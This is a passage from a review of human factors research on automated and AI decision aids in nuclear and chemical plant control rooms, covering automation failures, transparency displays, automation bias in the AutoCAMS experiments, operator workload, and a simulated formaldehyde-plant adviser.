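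The third reanalysis raised a more basic problem with how the scenarios had been classified. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had labeled six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce those labels from records of what the equipment did. They counted the actions of controllers, protections and automatic programs, measured how long each was active, and subtracted the work operators did manually. Different reasonable formulas ranked the scenarios so differently that almost any classification was possible.

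The lumberjack hypothesis is hard to apply to a whole plant because a reactor with automatic feedwater control and manual diagnosis is not clearly more or less automated than one with the opposite arrangement. The problem is smaller for a single aid. A procedure system that recommends an action is clearly more automated than one that only displays the step, and less automated than one that carries out the action. Designers can still ask whether the crew would cope if the system suddenly stopped working.

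### Students with more helpful procedures

An experiment with simpler procedures found the loss of awareness that the Halden crews did not show. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) had 20 students handle a simulated steam generator tube rupture. The students were studying nuclear engineering or a related subject and had never operated a plant. They received three hours of training and practised at least three times.

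Each student worked alone and used paper, electronic and computer-based procedures in random order. The electronic version showed the paper pages on a screen, with links between them. The computer-based version also displayed the readings and equipment needed for each step. None of the procedures carried out actions automatically, so even the computer-based version had less authority than many proposed AI systems.

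The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT once during each run. They also collected workload ratings and scored each student's performance.

| Change from paper to computer-based procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Operating performance | 21.9 points higher |
| Overall situation awareness | 16.5 percentage points lower |
| Noticing current readings | 18.8 percentage points lower |
| Understanding what the readings meant | No significant change |
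| Predicting what would happen next | 18.1 percentage points lower |
| Overall workload | Significantly lower |

Students probably missed the readings because the computer-based procedure put the relevant information on one screen, so they looked less at the other three. With paper, they had to search and noticed more while doing so. Electronic procedures fell between paper and computer-based procedures. They improved performance by 6.6 points over paper, and overall awareness did not differ significantly.

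Workload fell, but only physical demand, one of the six parts of the NASA-TLX questionnaire, differed significantly between the procedures. The students spent less effort handling procedures and moving between screens, but there was no clear evidence that the thinking became easier.

These results support the part of the lumberjack hypothesis about routine performance and awareness. They do not cover performance after a failure, because the computer-based procedure never failed. A fair test would make the procedure fail, for example by displaying the wrong generator's water level, and measure how long the student took to notice.

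The apparent conflict with Halden may come partly from differences in the questions. In SAGAT, operators answer questions about the situation at a given moment, while in the Halden questionnaire they identify which measurements matter. The students' understanding of the readings did not change significantly, even though they noticed fewer of them. Operators could plausibly learn from an automated procedure which readings are important while having less reason to check the current values. The two experiments also differed in expertise, teamwork and software, so this explanation needs a direct test.

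Missing current values is still a serious weakness in a control room. Most crews in the masked tube rupture recovered by noticing an unexpected water level, and a procedure that displays only the readings for the current step would make crews less likely to notice such a sign.

### Showing crews what the automation is doing

If automation reduces operators' awareness because they can't see what it is doing, showing them might solve the problem. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested this in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators.

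**Experiment 1** used displays that showed operators what local automatic equipment was doing. The equipment included controllers, protection systems, interlocks that block unsafe actions, limitation systems that keep values within their operating range, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. Without such displays, an operator who sees a pump stop may not know whether an interlock, a program or a fault stopped it. The displays appeared to improve human performance as expected.

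Experiment 2 applied transparency to the same types of equipment, and the benefits appeared again. The repeated result matters because crews are expensive to recruit and many findings in this field come from a single small experiment.

**Experiment 3** used a software "agent" that took control of the plant and carried out procedures. Crews could follow the agent's activity on dedicated displays, but the benefits seen earlier did not appear.

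Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency may work well for local equipment but that designers should be cautious about extending it to software agents. One plausible explanation is that the local displays revealed information that was otherwise hidden. A crew that already knows the procedure can often predict what an agent will do next, so a display of the agent's steps may add little. A separate display also gives operators another screen to monitor.

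The design of the experiments allows other explanations. The third experiment appears to be Halden's 2009 study of automated start-up, in which operators were unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant. That study also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, which may have made the effect of transparency harder to detect. Showing the same agent's activity on the ordinary plant displays would help separate the agent's effect from that of where operators have to look.

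*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "transparency" that can be confused. "Seeing into" automation means observing how it works, while "seeing through" it means using technology that works so smoothly it seems invisible. A designer who follows one meaning could violate the other. Control-room advisory systems are usually meant to let operators see into them, but operators may not want to see every calculation of a reliable controller during an emergency.

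Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed evidence for the best-known model of transparency in software agents, which US military researchers developed. Under this model, a display should show an agent's goals, reasons and predicted outcomes. Experiments sometimes found better performance or trust, but the effects on workload were inconsistent and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. The displays also implemented the model in different ways, so it is hard to know what the experiments tested. This evidence is too weak to justify assuming that an AI adviser will be safe because it explains itself.

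### When automation follows its design and still misleads

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to reconsider what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they criticise definitions that are too narrow or too broad and use three aviation events to challenge the narrow ones. If researchers count only breakdowns in the automation's own software or hardware as failures, they will miss many of the situations that confuse operators.

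An **elementary automation failure** is a fault within the automatic system itself that causes it to give no output or a wrong one. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists programming errors, broken hardware, lost power and faulty control logic among the causes. Examples include a diagnosis program that freezes during an emergency and one that names the wrong steam generator because of a coding error.

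In a **systemic automation failure**, the automatic system works as designed, but its interaction with the rest of the plant produces a harmful result. This can happen even when nothing is broken, for example if two controllers with sensible targets counteract each other. The category also includes automation that acts on a faulty sensor, masks a fault elsewhere or operates outside the conditions its designers assumed.

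The reaction vessel's controller hid a sticking valve by compensating for it, and the Toledo pump replaced light crude with heavy. Both are examples of automatic systems that had not malfunctioned, so repairing them would not have helped.

Skraaning also discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic software pushed the nose down in response to unreliable sensor readings. The software worked as designed but became uncontrollable with those inputs, and two crashes killed 346 people. Skraaning and colleagues report that the designers deliberately hid the software from the pilots, an example of seeing through automation. The important fact for the pilots was that they did not understand the aircraft's behavior.

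Under this wider definition, a stuck valve can cause an automation failure if it leads a procedure system to give misleading help. This partly answers Wickens and colleagues, but it does not settle the dispute over the 2002 experiment. If COPMA still gave useful support, the valve's failure was only the problem the crew had to solve.

### Which failure an AI adviser is likely to cause

An AI adviser could stop running or, despite accurate readings and relevant training data, report the wrong fault. Developers can find many of these basic failures by testing the adviser on known faults, and a crew can often notice a blank screen or advice that contradicts the instruments.

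Systemic failures are probably the greater danger during an emergency. The emergency may damage the sensors the adviser depends on, and the faults may occur in a combination absent from its training data. The controllers around it may also be changing the evidence it uses. High accuracy in ordinary tests offers little reassurance if those tests assume working sensors and familiar faults.

The crew may also be worse at catching errors that come from misleading plant readings, because they see the same readings as the adviser. Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser is wrong in 40 of 1,000 events, 20 because of its own software and 20 because of misleading readings. If the crew catches 80% of the software errors but only 20% of the others, they will follow wrong advice 4 times because of software and 16 times because of readings. Halving the software errors would prevent only 2 of those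 20 cases.

Elementary failures are harder to distinguish from other failures in AI than in a conventional controller. When a learned model misidentifies an unfamiliar fault, the error resembles an elementary failure, but the software may have worked as intended in conditions it was not suited to. Skraaning's scheme separately classifies breakdowns in human-automation interaction, including misleading support and systems presented as more capable than they are. It matters more that developers test for all of these problems than how the problems are classified.

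Skraaning described plans for Halden experiments running to 2026 that would test individual operators on a simulator of a small modular reactor, to measure the effect of systemic failures and find ways to help operators handle them. In one proposed type of scenario, automation masks plant faults while working to meet its set goals, and different automatic systems counteract each other. This is closer to the likely dangers of an AI adviser than an experiment in which a program suddenly gives a random wrong answer. But operators tested alone cannot challenge one another's diagnosis, as the reactor operator and supervisor did in the masked tube rupture, so the results would need confirmation with full crews.

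Transparency could help with a systemic failure if the display showed which readings the advice relied on and which contradicted it. An explanation of the adviser's reasoning alone could make mistaken advice more convincing to the crew, because the reasoning may be logical at every step even when it starts from a faulty sensor reading.

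## Laboratory tests of reliance under workload, fatigue and stress

In the stuck-valve experiment at Halden, the computerised procedure kept working, so the results cannot show how often people follow wrong advice. Psychologists have measured this on a simpler simulated plant, where they can introduce a wrong diagnosis at a chosen moment and log every reading a participant opens before acting. Nearly all the participants were students, so the error rates may not apply to licensed crews, but the logs show in detail how people come to accept bad advice.

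### A simulated plant with hidden readings

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within target ranges until a fault occurs. The nine possible faults, all in the oxygen or nitrogen equipment, include blocked valves, leaks and defective sensors.

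When a fault occurs, an alarm light comes on and a clock starts. The participant must identify the cause and choose a repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected equipment by hand. If the repair was correct, the light turns green and automatic control resumes. Otherwise the light stays red, and the participant must keep controlling the equipment by hand while looking for the real cause.

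Participants also do two secondary tasks, which measure how much attention they have left. They record the carbon dioxide level once a minute, and they click an icon as soon as it appears, which happens about twice a minute.

The tank levels, flows and history graphs are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds. This is unlike a real control room, but it lets the researchers use the clicks to record what each person looked at and when.

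Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of a diagnostic aid that identifies the fault when an alarm comes on. All three gave the same diagnosis but differed in how much they did afterwards.

| What the aid does | Mean time from alarm to correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range during faults |
|---|---|---|
| Names the fault | 28.3 s | 142.5 s |
| Also lists the actions to take | 28.5 s | 137.6 s |
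| Also carries out the actions once the participant approves | 20.9 s | 103.1 s |

All three aids improved performance. When the diagnosis was correct, students with an aid chose the right repair first time in nearly 100% of faults, compared with 91% for students without one. Workload ratings fell most with the aid that carried out the actions.

The time in the last row is shorter even though that aid was no better at diagnosis, apparently because students who could hand over the whole job with one click accepted the diagnosis sooner. When the researchers took the aids away for a final 40 minutes, these students were slightly worse at controlling oxygen by hand than at the start, while those who had carried out the actions themselves had improved. All three groups could still diagnose faults. The decline in manual skill fits the lumberjack hypothesis, but it was small and appeared only in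 the skill that the aid had taken over.

### How the researchers scored checking

To decide whether a student had checked enough, the researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm or contradict each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings and others needed three or four. The most complex needed two readings and two test actions, because the readings alone fitted two different faults. The score is

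checking = necessary steps completed before the repair order ÷ necessary steps.

A student who opened three of the four necessary readings would score 75%. The researchers kept a separate score for readings that were useful but not necessary.

As the session went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while their score for necessary steps stayed at about 93.5%. This seems sensible, since they had learned which readings gave them the answer. But checking fell from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the most complex, which took more effort to check. Most of the drop came from students whose aid carried out the repair. They usually opened the readings but skipped the test actions, so they could not tell which of the two possible faults had occurred.

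### Eighteen students followed the first wrong diagnosis

Of the 56 engineering students in the experiment, 14 used each aid and 14 used none. They trained for most of a 4.5-hour session and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told students with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row before it gave a wrong one.

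Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the evidence was clear enough for a trained person to diagnose it. Psychologists call this over-reliance on an aid automation bias.

The degree of automation did not significantly affect how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six did so with the simplest aid, seven with the aid that listed actions and five with the aid that carried them out. With only 14 people in each group, though, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

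The 43% error rate applies to only one fault in 19. Over all 19 faults, a student without the aid would have ordered about 1.7 wrong repairs, compared with about 0.4 for a student with the aid. At those rates, the aid could have been wrong on about one fault in five before it caused more wrong repairs than it prevented. Students would probably have checked more carefully if it had failed that often, which would have raised that limit.

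Under-reliance was rare. Students with aids almost always chose the right repair when the diagnosis was correct, so they can seldom have rejected good advice. Their caution did slow them by some seconds.

### Failing to look, and looking without taking it in

In 11 of the 18 errors, the student had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but ordered the repair anyway. The other seven happened because the student had stopped checking.

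Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis. Those who followed the diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of them had kept checking the readings without paying attention to what they saw.

The researchers tested this with another 88 students, who all used the aid that carried out repairs. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a planted wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

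Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. The remaining student knew what the contradicting readings showed but still followed the aid, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

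The result supports the idea that students looked at the reading without taking it in, but it rests on only four people, who were questioned after they had decided. A student might have noticed the low flow, forgotten it, and later recalled what the accepted diagnosis implied instead. Students who had noticed a contradiction would also remember it better because it was surprising. Recording eye movements during the check, or asking for the value before the student could order a repair, would distinguish a failure of attention from a failure of memory.

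The balance between the two kinds of error also varies. In another experiment with the same simulation, seven students accepted a wrong diagnosis during a daytime session. They had opened an average of only 61.5% of the necessary readings, so failing to check the readings explains more of those errors.

If people fail to look at the main readings, an aid can require them to open those readings before it accepts their approval. That would not have helped the 11 students who had already opened them. It would be better to require a judgement that depends on the reading, for example by having the operator enter the flow and say whether it is high or low before the diagnosis appears. A log of opened displays also does not prove that someone made an independent check.

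### What one visible error taught

The experiment with the 88 students also examined how experiencing a failure changes reliance. Half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and half saw only correct ones until the end. In each half, some students received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others received 20.

| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
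|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One earlier error reduced the overall rate from 20% to 5%. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not increase it significantly, which is surprising if people become more complacent the longer an aid is correct. But the sessions lasted two hours at most, and complacency may take months to develop.

After an early error, students' trust ratings dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high throughout. They carried out 97.4% of the necessary checking steps, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen an error. Anyone relying on the trust ratings alone would therefore have wrongly concluded that the students were becoming less careful as their trust recovered.

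Trainers could apply this result by planting a few errors in the aid's diagnoses during simulator sessions. The errors should resemble those the aid is likely to make, because absurd diagnoses might teach operators to catch only absurd ones. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts, because every participant saw the early and final errors on the same day.

### Sleep loss made students more careful

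Fatigue might make people rely more on an aid, since checking it takes effort. The Berlin laboratory where Manzey worked tested this by running AutoCAMS at night. Thirty-two engineering students each completed one session between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an aid that only named the fault, and half had one that also repaired it. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was at night for half the students.

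| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |

Tired students relied on the aid less. Slower thinking could explain the extra three seconds but not the extra readings, so they seem to have deliberately tried to compensate for being tired. But they rated their effort higher, and they responded to the icon more slowly as the night went on.

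The aid that carried out repairs helped most while it worked, because students who used it diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day. But when the researchers removed it, those students had much more trouble at night than by day. Fatigue did not increase over-reliance in this experiment, but it made losing a highly automated aid more harmful.

These results may not generalise far. The comparison of errors is between two separate groups of 16 people. The students were sleepy but only slightly impaired, with reactions about 5% slower on a standard test. They also faced one fault at a time, so they had attention to spare for extra checks, unlike an operator in an alarm flood. A methodical check could catch the aid's error, whereas an emergency may require people to change their plan. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes Washington State University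 research suggesting that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. A tired operator might therefore check the aid's diagnosis carefully but still be slow to think of a better one.

### Noise and social pressure

Researchers have used AutoCAMS and related simulations to study other kinds of stress, though most have measured performance and not reliance. In one experiment with noise, 60 participants could change how much of the work the automation did. They chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy, which partly explains why the noise did less harm to their performance. They relied more on the automation, but there is no reason to call this over-reliance, because handing work to a machine that does it well is a reasonable response to a distraction.

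In *Effects of social stress on performance and strain in complex multiple task environments*, Peifer, Sauer and Antoni (2020) tested 51 male students for two hours with and without social stress and 80-decibel noise. Social stress raised the students' heart rate and cortisol, a stress hormone, but did not significantly change their performance or how strained they said they felt.

In *Human and machine-induced social stress in complex work environments*, Thuillard, Audergon and colleagues (2023) told some of their 90 student participants that they were performing badly and excluded them from a group chat. This treatment came from a person for some and from the software for others. Performance did not change in either case.

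Such results are usually explained by psychologist Robert Hockey's model, in which people under stress protect the task they consider most important by trying harder and neglecting less important ones. The night-time AutoCAMS results fit this model well, because the students kept up their diagnoses but responded later to the icon. The social stress results fit only in part, because performance on the secondary tasks did not decline as Thuillard and colleagues had predicted. The stress may have been too mild, or the students may have had enough capacity for all the tasks.

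In another experiment, 76 engineering students learned an operating procedure for a simulated process and repeated it two weeks later, some of them under acute social stress. The stress mainly impaired the monitoring part of the job. Checking an adviser is also a kind of monitoring, so it might be among the first tasks that stress impairs in a control room, but the students had no adviser to check.

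In these experiments, the effect on reliance depended on the stressor. Sleep loss reduced over-reliance, noise increased people's use of automation, though it is unclear whether they used it too much, and social stress affected people's physiology more than their work. None of the experiments put people under the pressure of a plant becoming dangerous within minutes, when they must either act on the automation's advice or check it first.

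### Four explanations that make different predictions

These results are consistent with several explanations of how pressure affects reliance. People may have no attention left for checking the aid. Their attention may narrow to the most prominent cue, which is often the aid's message. They may compensate by checking more, because they feel tired or expect to answer for the result. Or their reliance may depend mostly on whether they have seen the aid fail.

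| Explanation | Checking under pressure | What should reduce acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No attention to spare | Falls for all readings | Taking away other tasks |
| Attention narrows to prominent cues | Falls mainly for inconspicuous readings | Making the contradicting reading conspicuous |
| People compensate | Rises, while minor tasks suffer | Making people aware of their fatigue or responsibility |
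| People react to a past error | Changes with the aid's record more than with pressure | Letting people see the aid fail |

One experiment could distinguish between the first two explanations. Participants would receive a wrong diagnosis under light and heavy workload. The reading that contradicts it would be large and bright for half of them and small and plain for the rest. Both displays would take the same number of clicks to open. If attention has run out, people under heavy load should miss both displays about equally often. If it has narrowed, they should miss mainly the plain one. Researchers could test compensation by telling some participants that they will have to justify their decisions afterwards. These participants should then check more, even under heavy load, but do worse on the minor tasks.

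The experiment would also need correct diagnoses, because a person who rejects everything will never follow a wrong one. Bainbridge cites an observation that people overrode a computer more when their workload was heavy. They might have been rejecting its advice without evaluating it, since someone too busy to evaluate advice can ignore it as easily as accept it. In AutoCAMS, accepting the diagnosis is easier because rejecting it means finding the fault oneself. In a control room where the crew already has a plan, ignoring the adviser may be easier.

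The evidence so far best supports the view that people are compensating when they are moderately fatigued, and reacting to past errors when an aid has visibly failed. The explanations can also be true together. A tired person might check more until the alarms arrive too fast, and then stop checking altogether.

The procedure for approving or vetoing an aid's actions can also create time pressure. Manzey and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with nearly the same task, in which the most automated aid acted after a fixed delay unless the participant vetoed it. Participants with this aid spent more time checking than those with a less automated one, and they coped better when the automation failed completely. One reason may be that they gained nothing by responding quickly. When an aid waits for approval, faster approval leads to a faster repair.

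### When skipping a check is reasonable

A person who checks every piece of advice gains little from having an adviser, so some unchecked acceptance must be reasonable. Let *e* be the probability that the advice is wrong in the present conditions, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *K* the cost of the check, including any delay. Checking is worthwhile if

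*edL* > *K*.

The AutoCAMS results give a rough idea of *d*. Eleven students opened everything and missed the contradiction, and 24 students caught it. Even if all 24 had opened everything, only 24 of the 35 students who made a full check, or 69%, would have found the error. The examples below therefore use 70%, and their other figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance advice is wrong | Loss if wrong advice is followed | Expected saving from a check | Cost of the check | Better choice |
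|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fault, plenty of time | 1% | $20,000 | $140 | $500 | Skip it |
| Serious fault, plenty of time | 1% | $1 million | $7,000 | $500 | Check |
| Serious fault, little time | 1% | $1 million | $7,000 | $50,000 | Act first |
| Serious fault, little time, damaged sensors | 20% | $1 million | $140,000 | $50,000 | Check |

Acting without a check is over-reliance in the second and fourth cases but not in the first and third. In the third case, if the action can be reversed, the operator should still check afterwards.

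This standard assesses a habit by its expected loss, whereas experimenters count every acceptance of a wrong diagnosis as over-reliance, so the two can classify the same behaviour differently. If a wrong repair order in AutoCAMS delayed a student by two minutes, then with one wrong diagnosis in 19 and a 69% chance of catching it, checking would have saved about four seconds per fault on average. Opening two to four readings probably took longer than that, so a student who cared only about time had good reason to stop checking. The students had instructions to check, and most of them did. Even so, the experiment shows what people do when wrong advice has minor consequences, and a plant operator would have far more reason to be careful.

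The damaged sensors in the last case make an error more likely, but they can also make a check less useful. If the operator checks the advice against the same faulty readings, *d* might fall from 70% to 20%. The expected saving would then be $40,000, less than the cost of the delay. The operator needs a different source of evidence, such as a colleague at the equipment, or a safe action that does not depend on the diagnosis.

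The hardest quantity to estimate is *e*. An aid that is wrong 15% of the time would still produce 18 correct diagnoses in a row about once in 20 attempts. A run of 18 therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 15%, and operators would need almost 300 correct diagnoses in a row to be equally confident that it is below 1%. Those diagnoses would also have to come from conditions like the ones the operators now face, and emergencies are too rare for any crew to build up such a record. Developers and plant managers are better placed to estimate error rates for different conditions, and they could tell operators in advance which kinds of advice always need a check.

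### Workload by task in the NRC's simulator

Whether a crew can carry out a check also depends on what else they are doing. The NRC has measured the workload of common control-room tasks at its Human Performance Test Facility, a programme that began in 2012. The NRC started the programme partly because much of its guidance on control-room design relied on research from aviation and the military.

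*Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which university students played reactor operators on a simplified simulator. A researcher played the senior operator so that each student received the same instructions in the same order. The tasks were checking (looking once to confirm an instrument's state), detection (watching a reading for changes) and response implementation (operating a control such as a valve).

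Detection was the hardest task and produced the highest workload in every session, regardless of which display the students used or which operator they played. Changing from a desktop display to a touchscreen had smaller effects, mostly on the mental work of locating things. The researchers used questionnaires and recordings of brain activity and heart rate, and found that workload and performance did not always change together. A student could perform well while working very hard, as the tired students did on AutoCAMS.

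This is a reason to give continuous watching to software, which does not get bored. But an operator who must then watch the software for mistakes has another detection task. An aid that prompts the operator to check a specific reading at a definite moment replaces some of that watching with an easier task.

More automation did not reliably reduce workload in later experiments at the facility. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared automation that needed human approval to act with automation that acted unless a human vetoed it. Participants worked through simulated emergency procedures as part of a three-person crew. The veto design sped up responses on some tasks, but in some scenarios it also raised workload and made people feel more hurried, especially on simpler tasks.

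One likely reason is that automating a simple action saves little effort, while the need to object in time adds a deadline. The earlier comparison of approval and veto left out this added deadline, and a crew facing several countdowns at once could have less time to think.

Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two designs. Watkins and colleagues found that participants' general trust in automation, measured beforehand, mattered more. It predicted how they used the system and what they thought of it. Training might need to treat people who expect automation to be perfect differently from those who start out sceptical.

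### From students to licensed crews

The NRC repeated its workload research with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator to test whether the results depended on using students. Hughes and colleagues say this further validated the earlier findings. Students are therefore a reasonable stand-in for operators when measuring the workload of simple, rule-based tasks. However, the students did no tasks that required deep knowledge of a plant, and the comparison does not cover whether experienced operators would follow wrong advice.

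Studies of pilots indicate that professional training does not prevent people from following an automated aid's wrong advice or misjudging which mode the automation is in. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used aids to deal with ice on the aircraft. Accurate aids helped them choose the right response, but inaccurate ones made them do worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do. In another simulator study, pilots misjudged the autopilot's mode even after looking at the display that showed it.

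The rate at which people followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid varied widely, even between groups using versions of the same simulation. Only 5% of the students who had already seen the aid fail followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with 75% of the participants in an earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues cite. Several differences between the laboratory and a control room could raise or lower the rate.

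- Operators know their plant far better than students know a simulation after a few hours, so a contradictory reading should stand out more.
- Students faced a fault every six or seven minutes. An operator may wait months for one, and may have years of good advice behind them when the aid first fails.
- The readings in AutoCAMS always contradicted the wrong diagnosis clearly, whereas a plant's readings may themselves be misleading.
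- A wrong repair order cost students some time. Operators could lose their plant or their licence, which gives them a stronger reason to check.

Crews also have more than one person. If two operators each had a 43% chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis and decided independently, both would accept it only 18% of the time. But two people who read the same message on the same screen are unlikely to be independent, and the second may accept it partly because the first did. Disagreement helped one Halden crew find the masked tube rupture. A crew with an aid could preserve the chance of disagreement by having one member look at the plant's readings and state a diagnosis before seeing the aid's.

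## An AI adviser tested in a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested an adviser that worked out its own diagnosis and recommendation from a simulated chemical plant's readings. In the AutoCAMS experiments, by contrast, researchers decided in advance when the aid would be right or wrong. Students who used the adviser acted much sooner on two simple faults, but the adviser did not clearly help with the hardest fault, which came with an alarm flood.

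### The plant and its three faults

The simulated plant reacts methanol with air to make 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour. The operator has an overview screen, a detailed view of one section and a support panel with the alarms and written procedures. When the adviser is switched on, the support panel also shows its suggestions in a box.

| Scenario | What fails | What the operator has to do |
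|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic control of the nitrogen flow into the methanol tank | Switch to manual and set the flow |
| 2 | The tank's main nitrogen supply | Switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the methanol pump meanwhile |
| 3 | Temperature control in the section that recovers heat | Call the supervisor, who sends someone to repair it, and keep the reactor from overheating until then |

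The nitrogen fills the space above the liquid methanol. As the pump draws methanol out, more nitrogen has to flow in to maintain the pressure. If the pressure falls too far, air may enter and form a flammable mixture, or the tank may collapse.

### How the adviser detects a fault

The adviser's main component is an influence diagram. This is a map of which quantities in the plant affect which others, with a probability for each link, together with the operator's options and the cost of each possible outcome. The designers took many of the probabilities from physics. For the tank, the gas law gives

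*P* ≈ 88,500 × *m* / *V*,

where *P* is the pressure in pascals, *m* is the mass of nitrogen in kilograms and *V* is the volume it fills in cubic metres. The model works with ranges instead of exact values. The designers therefore sampled 25 values from each range of mass and volume, calculated the pressures, and counted how many fell into each pressure range.

The tank has little margin for error. In the model, pressures from 101,200 to 102,600 pascals are safe, and anything below 96,800 is certain to cause an accident. A 5% fall in nitrogen density is enough to lower the pressure from the middle of the safe range to the accident threshold.

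To detect a fault, the adviser checks whether the readings make sense together. For a set of readings *ε*, it calculates

conf(*ε*) = log [*P*(*ε*₁) × *P*(*ε*₂) × … × *P*(*ε*ₙ) / *P*(*ε*₁, *ε*₂, …, *ε*ₙ)].

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing all the readings together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is the probability the model gives that combination. A positive score means the combination is less likely in the model than if the readings were unrelated, which the adviser treats as a conflict. The adviser then adds a possible fault to the readings and recalculates. If the score becomes negative, the fault explains the conflict.

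In an invented example, the controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, but the two occur together only 1% of the time. The score is log(0.045 / 0.01) = 1.5, so there is a conflict. The control valve has failed 1% of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.8% of the time. Adding the failure lowers the score to log(0.00045 / 0.008) = −2.9. The readings raise the probability of a failed valve from 1% to 80%.

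This method can only find faults that the designers put in the model. They considered it infeasible to model the whole plant within the project, so they modelled the tank for the first two scenarios and built a smaller model for the third. The experiment therefore shows how people work with an adviser whose model includes the fault, and gives no evidence about faults missing from the model.

### How it chooses what to recommend

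The influence diagram projects the tank's state over ten one-minute steps, using the pressure it predicts for each minute as the starting point for the next. It then gives each action *a* an expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *U*(*a*, *h*ⱼ) × *P*(*h*ⱼ | *ε*).

Here *h*ⱼ is a possible state or outcome, *P*(*h*ⱼ | *ε*) is its probability given the readings, and *U* is its value, which is negative for an accident. The adviser recommends the action with the highest total. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a cost of about $1 million for a tank explosion. If leaving the controller in automatic gave a 30% chance of such an accident, and manual control gave a 1% chance, the expected utilities would be −$300,000 and −$10,000. The forecast assumes that the operator makes the best decision at every step, so it may be too optimistic if the operator is slow or confused.

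The influence diagram can recommend only a range of values. A second program chooses an exact value within it, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a score. The score here is

*r* = −Σ |*y*ᵢ − target for *y*ᵢ|,

so the program does best when it keeps each measurement *y*ᵢ close to its target. In scenario 1, the whole adviser works as follows.

1. The controller is in automatic mode, which normally keeps the nitrogen flow at 3.9 to 4 m³/h, but the flow is much lower. The readings conflict.
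2. Adding a control valve failure removes the conflict, so the adviser reports that fault.
3. Switching to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 m³/h has the highest expected utility.
4. The learned program proposes 5.6 m³/h. This is inside the range, so the operator sees it. If it had proposed 7.5, the operator would have seen only the range.

The last step is a sensible way to use a program whose reasoning is hard to inspect. It guards against a strange value from the learned program but not against a mistaken diagnosis, because the range depends on the same diagnosis.

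### Faster actions, but little change in the outcome

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All had procedures on the screen, and 25 also had the adviser. The timing results cover 21 people in each group.

| Average time | Without the adviser | With the adviser | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: switch to manual | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
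| Scenario 1: last adjustment of the nitrogen flow | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Scenario 2: switch to manual | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Scenario 2: switch to the backup supply | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Scenario 3: switch to manual | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Scenario 3: last action before the temperature spiked | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The original table gives no unit. The definitions come from *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same experiments. It measures the times in seconds, in most cases from the start of the fault.

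The clearest benefit is that people with the adviser switched to the backup supply almost three and a half minutes sooner. The time of the last adjustment in scenario 1 is harder to interpret because someone who set the flow correctly and then kept fine-tuning it would still have a long time.

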